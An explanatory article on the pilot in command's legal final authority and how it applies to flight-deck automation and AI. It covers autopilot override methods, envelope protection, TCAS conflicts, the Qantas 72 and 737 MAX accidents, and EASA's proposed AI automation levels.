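# Pilot authority over AI on the flight deck: override rules, over-reliance and explainable displays

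## What does it mean that the pilot in command has the final say?

The pilot in command is legally responsible for a flight and has final authority over it. On an airliner this is normally the captain, who flies with a first officer. In a light aircraft it is often the only pilot on board. Computers have long done most of the physical work of flying an airliner, and developers now offer artificial intelligence (AI) systems that interpret a situation, recommend an action or carry it out. These systems call into question the assumption, described by Eding Yi in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), that people make the important decisions in flight and machines help to carry them out.

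### The legal rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for civil flying, gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command" in the current edition of its Rules of the Air, *Annex 2* (2024). This covers where the aircraft goes and what it does on the way. The operator, usually an airline, designates the pilot in command; in private flying, the owner does. Countries apply the Annex through their own laws, and over the high seas it applies without exception. The European Union copied the sentence on final authority into *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012).

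The American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, states in a single sentence that the pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. The basic EU law on aviation safety, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), covers responsibility and authority in separate points of Annex V. One makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft and everyone on board. The other requires that this pilot have the authority to give all commands and take any appropriate action for safety.

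The detailed EU air operations rules, published on EUR-Lex, call the pilot in command the commander. The commander is responsible for the people on board from boarding the aircraft until leaving it, and for operating an aeroplane from when it is ready to taxi until it has stopped and its engines have shut down. The UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander* has the same wording on these points.

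Final authority still operates inside a dense set of rules. The commander has to see that the crew follow the airline's operations manual, and may accept an aircraft with a defective part only within limits laid down in an approved list. Air traffic controllers issue clearances that a pilot ordinarily follows. What the law adds is a power to break out of these rules when safety demands it, and the three legal systems draw that power differently:

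- ICAO allows a departure from the rules of the air where circumstances make it "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety".
- The American rule applies in an in-flight emergency that calls for immediate action. The pilot may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report if the regulator asks for one.
- The EU's basic law turns the power into a duty. In an emergency that endangers the aircraft or the people on board, the pilot must take any action "he/she considers necessary in the interest of safety", and must notify the local authority without delay if the action broke local rules.

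The European wording bases the decision on what the pilot considers necessary at the time. This gives the pilot wide discretion, but it assumes the pilot has formed a view of the situation. A pilot who has only a machine's recommendation, and does not independently understand the facts behind it, has the legal power to decide but little basis for using it.

### Authority and responsibility

The person with the authority to decide is usually also responsible, meaning they must answer for the result. But delegating work to someone else affects authority and responsibility differently.

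A captain who lets the first officer or an autopilot fly the landing remains responsible for the flight. ICAO holds the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not". This responsibility comes with the position, so delegating a task does not transfer it. The operator is also responsible for its procedures and training, and the manufacturer for its design. An investigation or a court may find fault with either, but the pilot is still responsible for the flight.

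Under the EU air operations rules, the emergency power belongs to the commander or to "the pilot to whom conduct of the flight has been delegated". The rule makes no provision for equipment in that role. ICAO also defines the pilot in command as a pilot, and the remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft as a person. As these texts stand, a machine can do any amount of the flying without becoming the party in command.

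Another provision in American airline rules, written with human crews in mind, also bears on AI. Under the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the captain has full authority over other crew members' duties, even if the captain lacks the certificates needed to perform them. Aviation has therefore long accepted that captains can command work they could not do themselves. This is tolerable with a human specialist because a licence shows that the specialist is competent, and the captain can ask them why they want to do something. For an AI system, certification would have to replace the licence, and some form of explanation would have to replace the specialist's answers.

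The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "authority" in a narrower technical sense, to mean the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. It sorts AI systems into levels by how the pilot and the machine share that authority. In this sense, a system can have authority over a particular task, such as choosing a speed, while the pilot keeps legal authority over the flight.

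### How a crew and its automation divide the work

An airline crew divides its work by role as well as by rank. On each leg, one pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the automation. The other, called the pilot monitoring, usually works the radio, reads checklists, and watches both the flight path and the other pilot's actions. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one leg to the next, but the captain stays in command throughout and so often has final authority while the first officer is flying.

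Three pieces of conventional automation matter most here. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a target, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet. The flight director calculates how to meet the same kind of target but shows this guidance as bars or a symbol on the pilot's display, and the pilot follows it by hand. The flight management system stores the route, calculates speeds, fuel and descent points, and can send targets to the autopilot and flight director. Many aircraft also have an autothrottle, which sets engine power.

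The automation works in modes, each of which determines what the system holds constant. For example, one vertical mode keeps a chosen rate of descent, while another keeps a chosen angle. Pilots select some modes, and the software changes others automatically, as when a climbing aircraft nears its selected altitude and begins to level off. A strip at the top of the main flight display shows the active modes in abbreviations.

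Modes often cause misunderstandings because one control can mean different things in different modes. On early Airbus A320s, the pilot dialled both descent rate and descent angle into the same window. The digits 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute in one mode and 3.3 degrees in the other. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees is only about 850 feet per minute. The computer would execute either instruction correctly, so a pilot who meant 3.3 degrees but was in the descent-rate mode would descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

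### Four functions that designers can automate

"Automation" covers too many things to be useful as a single quantity. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided it into four functions that follow the steps a person takes to handle a problem.

The first function is acquiring information, as when weather radar detects a storm ahead and shows it on a screen. The second is analysing that information. For example, the flight management system combines wind, route and fuel flow to predict how much fuel will remain at the destination. The third is deciding. A collision avoidance system compares possible manoeuvres against another aircraft's path and instructs the pilot to climb or descend. The last is acting, as when the autopilot turns the aircraft onto a new heading.

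Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A ten-step scale describes the range for decisions and actions. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. Further up, it lists options, then suggests one, then carries out the suggestion if the person approves. Higher still, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at the top it decides and acts without regard to the person. An ordinary autopilot scores high on acting and low on deciding, since a human chose the heading. A collision avoidance system that only gives instructions has the opposite scores.

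This separation shows how a pilot can keep the final say in law but lose some of it in practice. If software filters and interprets the sensor data, the pilot still makes the decision, but bases it on the software's version of the situation. Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed that designers judge any division of work first by its effects on the human's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by reliability and the consequences of errors.

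### What machine learning adds, and where it has reached

In conventional avionics, engineers specify what the software must do in each condition, write the code, and test it against those requirements. In machine learning, they choose a model with many adjustable values, and a training procedure sets those values so that the model's outputs fit the examples it is given. Machine learning can therefore automate tasks for which nobody could write adequate rules, such as spotting a small aircraft against cluttered ground in a camera image.

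Machine learning also changes what a pilot can know about the equipment. Mode logic may be confusing, but a pilot can learn it from the manual. A trained model has no comparable list of rules, and it can perform worse on inputs unlike its training examples even when no component has failed. The system may then show a wrong answer as plainly as a right one. Not every AI system is like this. In June 2026 EASA widened its draft technical guidance to cover symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules and logic, and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward.

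Reports from 2026 put different functions at very different stages. Garmin's Autoland is the most capable certified system. It can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot is incapacitated, which covers all four functions of the model. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have approved it for a single-engine turboprop (AirPro News, *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026), and the FAA approved it for another on 30 September (Comoglio, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*, 2026). These approvals are weak evidence about machine learning, because conventional programmed rules are enough to select a runway and fly to it. They do show that regulators will certify a machine to take over an entire flight when no pilot can.

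Flight trials have gone further in military aviation. The French manufacturer Dassault has flown two AI cockpit algorithms on its Rafale fighter and intends them for a version of the aircraft due in the 2030s, according to AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026).

Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products. Some are developing systems for transport and military aircraft, but much of the development is in general aviation, meaning mostly private and light aircraft. Daedalean's PilotEye, for example, automates information gathering by using cameras to detect collision hazards. Merlin Pilot is intended first as a virtual safety pilot and later as a system for autonomous flight. Siff found some general aviation products already on the market, but these may not be certified, since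 a private pilot can carry a tablet app that no airworthiness authority has examined. *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (AirPro News, 2026) describes an approval Merlin gained in August, which recognises the company as a design organisation but does not certify the product.

AI tools that help crews make decisions are at an earlier stage. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists that EASA selected from 50 submissions for a showcase in Cologne. It is named after a checklist that European crews use for decisions: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The software organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty, and its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Airbus is looking at pilot assistance as an early use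 of its agreement with the French AI company Mistral, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. Pilots have also tried research prototypes that help airline crews choose a diversion airport, but mostly in simulators.

None of these announcements amounts to certification of a machine-learning system that decides or acts on an airliner. The European rules for such systems are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026, and Ryan found in September that it had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation regulators, the agency describes its approach as human-centred, but that description leaves open how much the human can be expected to notice.

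### Terms for reliance and intervention

A pilot who relies on a system that works is using it properly. Problems arise when the pilot relies on it for more than it can do, and researchers distinguish two ways this happens.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too rarely, given how it could fail, and therefore missing failures. A pilot who stops comparing the autopilot's altitude with the cleared altitude because the two have always matched is complacent in this sense. The term describes how someone pays attention and need not imply laziness.

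Automation bias is using a system's output in place of one's own search for information. It can lead a pilot to follow wrong advice, such as diverting to an airport that a decision aid recommends when the weather report on the next screen rules it out. It can also lead a pilot to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Over-reliance, the general term for the effect of complacency and automation bias, means relying on a system where doing so makes the outcome worse.

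Both can erode situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A pilot can do the first without the other two. For example, a pilot may read a falling airspeed correctly but not connect it with an autothrottle that has stopped adding power, and so not foresee that the aircraft is about to stall.

An override is a pilot's action that takes precedence over a system's action or decision, whether or not the system stays on. On many Boeing aircraft, a pilot can override an engaged autothrottle by pushing the thrust levers forward by hand. Disengagement switches a system off and returns control to the pilot, as when the pilot presses the autopilot disconnect button. How much control returns depends on the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so flight-control software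 still processes every input after the autopilot is off.

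## Who prevails today when the pilot and the automation disagree?

Pilots of today's airliners can take over from the autopilot at any time, in several ways. They have less authority over the flight-control software that keeps running after the autopilot is off. When a collision is imminent, the rules require them to follow an automated instruction even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

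### Ways to take over from an autopilot

Each pilot has a quick-disconnect button on the control wheel or sidestick. Pressing it once disconnects the autopilot and sets off a warning, which usually continues until the pilot presses the button again. A similar button on the thrust levers disconnects the autothrust (also called the autothrottle). According to the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a pilot should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without changing grip. Disconnecting the autopilot is the quickest remedy for an autopilot fault because the pilot does not need to work out what has gone wrong first.

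A pilot can also push or pull the controls against the autopilot. The FAA uses "override" only for actions like this, taken without first disengaging the automation. Many autopilots disconnect once the force is strong enough to show that it is deliberate. On some aircraft this takes 25 pounds of force at the column or wheel, and more during approach and landing, when an accidental disconnection would be a greater nuisance. Other autopilots stay on while the pilot overpowers them. Pilots are most likely to use force when they have to manoeuvre immediately, such as after a collision warning.

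Selecting another mode leaves the autopilot on but changes what it does. If the autopilot is following the stored route towards a storm, the pilot can select a heading mode and turn a knob to change the aircraft's direction. This takes less effort than flying by hand, but it works only if the pilot knows which mode is active and the new one engages.

Lastly, pilots can switch off a component or cut its power. Airliners have switches for individual flight computers, sensor units and the motor that trims the tail. This method is the most demanding because the pilot has to identify the faulty component. The FAA accepts moving the autopilot's engagement switch to "off" as a backup to the disconnect button, but not pulling a circuit breaker.

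### What the certification rules require

The US rule for these systems, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, is section 25.1329 of the standards for large aircraft. The European standards, CS-25, have a paragraph with the same number and substantially the same requirements. Regulators aligned the two deliberately. The FAA asked an advisory committee to recommend how to harmonise them in *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System Requirements Harmonization and Technology Update* (1997).

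The older American text, FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", but set no standard for what happened if they used the controls against it. The stricter rule goes back to a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019). The crew of an Airbus A300 accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away during the approach. They apparently did not understand how to disengage or override the automation, and the aircraft stalled, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Its software lacked an update that would have disengaged the automation when a pilot pushed the control column forward. The pilot's training simulator and the Boeing 747 he had flown for most of his career both behaved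 differently from the A300.

The current rule limits the transient that may follow when a pilot takes over. A transient is a disturbance that neither the pilot's inputs nor the weather would explain. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause only a minor transient, which might slightly increase workload or cause some discomfort in the cabin. In rare conditions or after a failure, it may cause a significant transient, which could cause non-fatal injuries. Even then, recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

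The usual source of such a jolt is trim. An airliner's tail has elevators, which change the aircraft's pitch quickly, and a horizontal stabiliser, which moves more slowly to hold a pitch without constant effort. Suppose the autopilot is trying to climb and the pilot pushes the column forward:

1. The elevators move to lower the nose.
2. The autopilot trims the stabiliser to raise the nose.
3. The two effects roughly cancel, so the aircraft seems steady while the conflict builds up.
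4. The pilot relaxes the push or disconnects the autopilot, the elevators return to neutral, and the stabiliser pitches the nose up sharply.

Under the eCFR text, an autopilot must not create a potential hazard when pilots apply force to override it. The FAA's guidance applies this to trim, which should not run against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disconnects. Pilots must also be able to move the thrust levers against the autothrust without excessive force. The rule does not specify how much force disconnects an autopilot, but the guidance gives 25 pounds as an example.

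Other requirements concern what pilots can see and hear. Losing the autopilot must trigger a visual and an audible warning, while losing the autothrust requires only a lower-level caution. The display must show the current mode, any mode waiting to engage, and any mode change. The position of a selector switch is not enough to indicate the mode, since software can change the mode without moving the switch. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the disconnect button failed.

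The rule has two gaps. FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) applies it only to new designs and significant product changes, so older designs can keep flying under the older text. The rule also covers only flight guidance (the autopilot, flight director and autothrust), so it does not settle how far other software may go in limiting or countering a pilot who is already flying by hand.

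### Limits that stop the pilot and limits that resist

Envelope protection is flight-control software that stops or resists inputs that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Airbus uses hard limits. ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) describes how the A330's computers normally prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits on bank, pitch, speed, structural load and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. If the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, the aircraft responds only as far as the software allows.

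These limits apply in full only under what Airbus calls normal law. After certain failures, the computers switch to alternate law, which drops some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack. After further failures, they switch to direct law, which has no envelope protection and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the pilot's inputs.

Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 and 787 use soft limits. As the aircraft nears a limit, the controls become heavier or push back, but a pilot who keeps applying force can go past it. If the pilot banks too steeply, for example, the wheel pushes back towards level, but the pilot can resist it and hold the bank.

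Hard limits help most when a pilot has to act fast and cannot judge the edge of the envelope. A pilost who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull back fully and leave the software to prevent a stall. With soft limits, the same pilot might pull too little, or pull through the resistance and stall. The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot diving towards the ground may reasonably choose to overstress the wings rather than hit it. Soft limits also let the pilot override the software if it is working from false data.

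Hard limits can fail when sensor data is inaccurate, and soft limits can fail when the pilot cannot tell within seconds whether the software is right. Hard limits can also disappear just when a crew is in difficulty. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice in the airspeed probes led the computers to switch to alternate law, which removed stall protection, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service. Accident totals cannot easily show which approach is safer, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

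### When a collision warning contradicts the controller

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), known as ACAS in international rules, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before the closest point. About 35 seconds before that point, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilot has about five seconds to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute.

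TCAS normally leaves the flying to the pilot, unlike automatic ground avoidance on some fighters, but the rules give the pilot little choice about the manoeuvre. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European rule, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

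The pilot may refuse a TCAS advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* also keeps the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision. But TCAS has much of the authority over this decision, in EASA's sense of the word.

The priority was much less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. One controller in Zurich was working alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart, while maintenance had put the visual conflict alert and the main telephones out of service. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute:

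- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly.
- 36 seconds before, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757 crew complied.
- The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was saying "climb". The commander replied that the controller was "guiding us down".
- 29 seconds before, the controller repeated the instruction to descend.
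- 8 seconds before, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb faster.

Both aircraft were still descending when they collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people died.

German investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide for pilots called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also stressed that pilots should follow it even when a controller's instructions conflicted. The 757 operator's manual gave TCAS clear priority. Both approaches left the decision to a human crew. Either could have worked if everyone had used it, but the two crews followed different approaches and both aircraft descended.

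The Tupolev crew's choice was not unusual. Pilots from British and Danish airlines and the Royal Air Force were among those who told Learmount, writing for *Flight International*, that they would probably have obeyed the controller too, though they knew this went against their procedures. In Japan 17 months earlier, the crew of a Boeing 747 had followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend, despite a TCAS advisory to climb. They avoided hitting another airliner only by a last-moment manoeuvre that seriously injured nine people.

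According to FlightGlobal, the German investigators held that the design of TCAS allows pilots no response to an advisory except to follow it. This is because the advisories are coordinated between aircraft, and each is safe only if the other crew does not manoeuvre the same way. A pilot who uses independent judgement can therefore make the other crew's correct response dangerous. ICAO strengthened its procedures accordingly, with effect from November 2003.

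Not all crews followed the clearer rule. In 2011, a business jet crew in Swiss airspace obeyed a controller's instruction to descend despite a contrary TCAS advisory, creating a high risk of collision with an Airbus A319, according to FlightGlobal. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reviewed 90 losses of separation in 2015. Seven were in the most severe class, and in two of those a crew had not followed a TCAS advisory. These cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that crews can still prevail over the system when the rule requires them to follow it.

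### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Three units measured speed, altitude, angle of attack and other data for its displays and flight computers. At 12:40:26 local time, one unit began sending intermittent false values. Two seconds later, the autopilot disconnected itself and the captain took manual control. The crew briefly engaged the second autopilot, but the captain disconnected it because the airspeed was unreliable.

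Two minutes after the false data began, the flight-control computers abruptly pitched the nose down in response to false spikes in the angle-of-attack readings. Their software was meant to filter out such spikes by using a stored value for 1.2 seconds when one reading differed sharply from the others. But it could not correctly handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once. For about two seconds this had no effect, and the aircraft fell 150 feet. The controls then responded normally, and he recovered after the aircraft had lost 690 feet in all. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many of the injured had hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the same thing happened again, less violently.

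The usual ways of overriding an autopilot were no help because the autopilot was already off. The crew could have stopped the false data by shutting down the faulty unit with an overhead switch, but they had little reason to do so. The ATSB found that none of the messages before the first dive indicated a problem with the flight controls or required urgent action. One message reported a fault in the part of the unit that measures the aircraft's motion, but none reported a fault in the part that measures angle of attack. The action listed on the screen was to switch the captain's display to another data source, which left the faulty unit running. Meanwhile, the crew faced false stall and overspeed warnings and repeated chimes that they could not silence.

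The crew had two minutes to find a fault that their displays did not identify, and then their sidestick inputs had no effect for two seconds. However, the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340 in which this flaw had pitched an aircraft down. It also judged a worse outcome very unlikely. Airbus later redesigned the software. The case is a strong argument for better checks on sensor data, but weaker evidence that hard limits do more harm than good.

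### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots' inputs always took effect, but software repeatedly counteracted them. The aircraft's engines are larger than those on the previous 737 and mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2022). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down at high angles of attack, making the column feel heavier. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

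The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. A pilot facing a false activation had three main responses:

- Pulling back on the column raised the nose with the elevators but did not stop the trim. On every earlier Boeing, moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabiliser, according to an international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019).
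- Pressing the trim switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS started again after five seconds, according to *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*.
- Moving two cutout switches removed electrical power from the trim motor and stopped MCAS for good. The pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

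Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning began to shake the captain's column at lift-off and continued for most of the flight. Alerts also showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS first activated about two minutes after lift-off, when the crew retracted the flaps. It stopped when they extended the flaps again and resumed when they retracted them.

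Over the next five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered it each time with the trim switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. About a minute later, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force when the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The crew had about nine minutes from the first activation to the crash, far longer than the Qantas captain had, but they had no explanation for what was happening. The manuals and training did not mention MCAS, which made the problem hard to diagnose, according to the Indonesian investigators' report quoted by The Independent. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the remedy was in the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The day before, a different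 crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches and landed safely. The override worked, but pilots had to recognise the problem to know that they should use it.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew had even less time because the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). The left sensor again gave a false high reading, and the automatic trim again pushed the nose down. These pilots did use the cutout switches, but they could not then turn the trim wheel by hand. Because of concern about the force this takes, the FAA required tests of it before the aircraft returned to service.

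The original approval of MCAS had depended on pilots responding correctly within seconds. Boeing's redesign made overriding it depend much less on the pilot diagnosing the fault. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and ignores them if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can activate only once for each period of high angle of attack, and a limit on how much it can trim the aircraft ensures that the pilot can control the aircraft with the column alone.

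The crashes also made the difference between the manufacturers less clear. Boeing had long been associated with giving the pilot final authority, but in a commentary on Lion Air 610, the pilot and writer James Albright described critics' charge that the company had been caught "giving some supremacy to the computers".

### Who prevails, by mechanism

| Mechanism | Who prevails | What the pilot must notice first |
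|---|---|---|
| Quick-disconnect button | The pilot, over the autopilot | The autopilot is doing something unwanted |
| Force on the controls | The pilot, over the autopilot | The same, and then whether the autopilot is still on |
| Selecting another mode | The pilot, until the mode changes again | Which mode is active |
| Switching off a component | The pilot | Which component is at fault |
| Hard envelope limit (Airbus) | The software, in normal law | Whether the sensor data are false, and which unit is sending them |
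| Soft envelope limit (Boeing) | A pilot who keeps applying force | Whether there is good reason to exceed the limit |
| TCAS advisory | The advisory, over the controller; the pilot may refuse if following it would endanger the aircraft | The advisory, and any danger in following it |
| Original MCAS | The software, repeatedly, until the pilots cut power to the trim | The stabiliser is moving, and will move again after each correction |

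## What do the proposed rules for AI require about override?

No European or American aviation rule yet deals specifically with how a pilot overrides an AI system. EASA made the most detailed proposal in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). The paper sorts AI systems into levels by how the pilot and the system share authority, and adds design objectives for manufacturers. Up to level 2, the pilot must be able to intervene at any time. At level 3A, a person can override the system only when safety or security requires it, and at level 3B nobody can override it.

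### EASA's levels

EASA based its AI levels on the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, from acquiring information to acting. At level 1, the system supports the pilot, who makes the decision. At levels 2 and 3, the system can decide and act automatically, and EASA uses four terms for the control a person keeps over it.

| EASA AI level | What the system does | Authority left to the pilot |
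|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to make a decision | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically on directed decisions | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, supervised | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts automatically, safeguarded | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts automatically, non-supervised | None, because no person takes part |

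- Directed: the pilot can cross-check every decision the system makes and intervene in every action.
- Supervised: the pilot can intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions in "relative independence". The pilot and the system share a picture of the situation.
- Safeguarded: a person oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it.
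- Non-supervised: no person is involved, so no person can override.

EASA calls the pilot's ability to intervene in every decision "and/or" action "a strong prerequisite" for level 2. The "and/or" means that a level 2B system may take a decision the pilot has not checked, as long as the pilot can stop the action that follows. This works for a turn or a descent, which the pilot can see and reverse, but less well when the system decides to do nothing. If it decides that a fuel problem does not justify a diversion, the pilot has no action to stop.

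At level 3A, the person's authority depends on an alert. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alert sounds. This arrangement is weakest against faults the equipment does not detect, as happened on Qantas flight 72.

The applicant, usually the manufacturer seeking approval, must classify the whole system by its highest capability. A system that only gives advice during cruise but can set up the aircraft for landing by itself is therefore classified as level 2 for the entire flight. If in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher level.

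EASA assigns an AI level only to systems with at least one machine-learning model. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX repeatedly overrode its pilots, but it would not have received a level because it ran on conventional code. A manufacturer could write a similar function in conventional code today, and it would have to meet only the general certification standards, not EASA's AI objectives.

EASA is also inconsistent about whether a level 1 system may act. In its overview, it leaves all actions at this level to the human, but in a note in the detailed guidance it accepts that some level 1 systems may act automatically and treats this as irrelevant to the classification. A level 1 system could then carry out a suggestion once the pilot approves it, even though EASA's new human-factors guidance for this level covers only explanations.

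### Choosing a diversion airport at four levels

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill on a flight from Madrid to Warsaw while the aircraft is over eastern France. Lyon, Geneva and Basel are all within reach.

At level 1B, the system compares the weather, runways and flying times, and lists Geneva first. The captain chooses an airport and the crew enter the new route. For this level, EASA gives the example of an assistant that offers the best diversion option.

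At level 2A, the captain chooses Geneva. The system then enters the route, starts the descent and configures the aircraft for the approach, under a division of tasks the designers fixed in advance. EASA also lets a 2A system make decisions if the pilot can monitor and override them. In its example, the system decides to continue an automatic landing, but the pilot decides to abandon it.

At level 2B, a virtual co-pilot selects Geneva, begins the turn and gives its reasons by voice. The captain replies that there are thunderstorms near Geneva, and they settle on Lyon. The system takes over the radio while the captain flies. The captain could have stopped the turn at any moment but did not have to approve it beforehand.

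At level 3A, the system selects Geneva and flies there. A supervisor on the ground, perhaps responsible for several aircraft, receives an alert and can intervene if landing at Geneva would be unsafe. Under EASA's definition, the supervisor cannot override the system just because Lyon would be a better choice.

If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft continues towards Warsaw at level 1B but goes to Geneva at level 2B. The level therefore determines the destination when a pilot is too distracted or overloaded to respond, although the law gives the pilot the same final authority in both cases.

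EASA considers that the pilot stays accountable throughout level 2, as today, but does not extend this to level 3. It expects the transfer of authority at that level to need "specific considerations" about who is accountable for the result. That question was still open in September 2026, when EASA suggested that other regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

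### The existing rule on flight-deck design

The AI objectives build on CS 25.1302, a paragraph in the European certification standards for large aeroplanes. This paragraph requires manufacturers to design a flight deck that prevents crew errors as far as possible and helps the crew manage those that still happen. The associated guidance covers controls, information presentation, system behaviour and error management. It also notes that nobody can predict how likely a given crew error is.

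One part of the paragraph already concerns override. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and must let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". The American standards have the same requirement in a paragraph with the same number. The requirement covers more equipment than the rule on autopilots, section 25.1329, because it applies to any system that the crew use on the flight deck.

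EASA considers CS 25.1302 a valid starting point for level 1 systems. It adds no objectives at level 1A, because it expects pilots to use an AI-enhanced traffic display much as they use existing displays. It adds objectives on explanations at level 1B and on how the pilot and the system work together at level 2.

The words "predictable" and "appropriate" in the paragraph are hard to apply to AI. "Predictable" is a demanding standard for a trained model because a pilot cannot learn its behaviour from a list of rules. "Appropriate" does not settle whether the pilot or the system prevails, since a regulator could reasonably find both a hard envelope limit and a soft one appropriate to the task. The AI objectives needed to be more specific, and in some respects they are.

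### The objectives that bear on override

EASA wrote its objectives for human-AI teaming (HF-01 to HF-09) mainly for level 2B, where the pilot and the system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute the work during the flight.

HF-04 requires the system to be able to ask the pilot for a cross-check. Airline crews often require one person to confirm another's decision before anyone acts on it, which reduces errors and keeps both people informed. The system must provide the information early enough for the pilot to intervene and through a suitable channel, such as a display instead of speech when the radio is busy.

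The objective covers only decisions that "procedures" require someone to validate, so an airline or manufacturer that wrote fewer cross-checks into its procedures would leave the pilot with fewer decisions to confirm. The guidance under the objective is broader, and at level 2A it calls for feedback that lets the pilot double-check or veto any decision or action. Regulators writing a final rule would have to choose between these two versions and state what the system does if the pilot does not answer.

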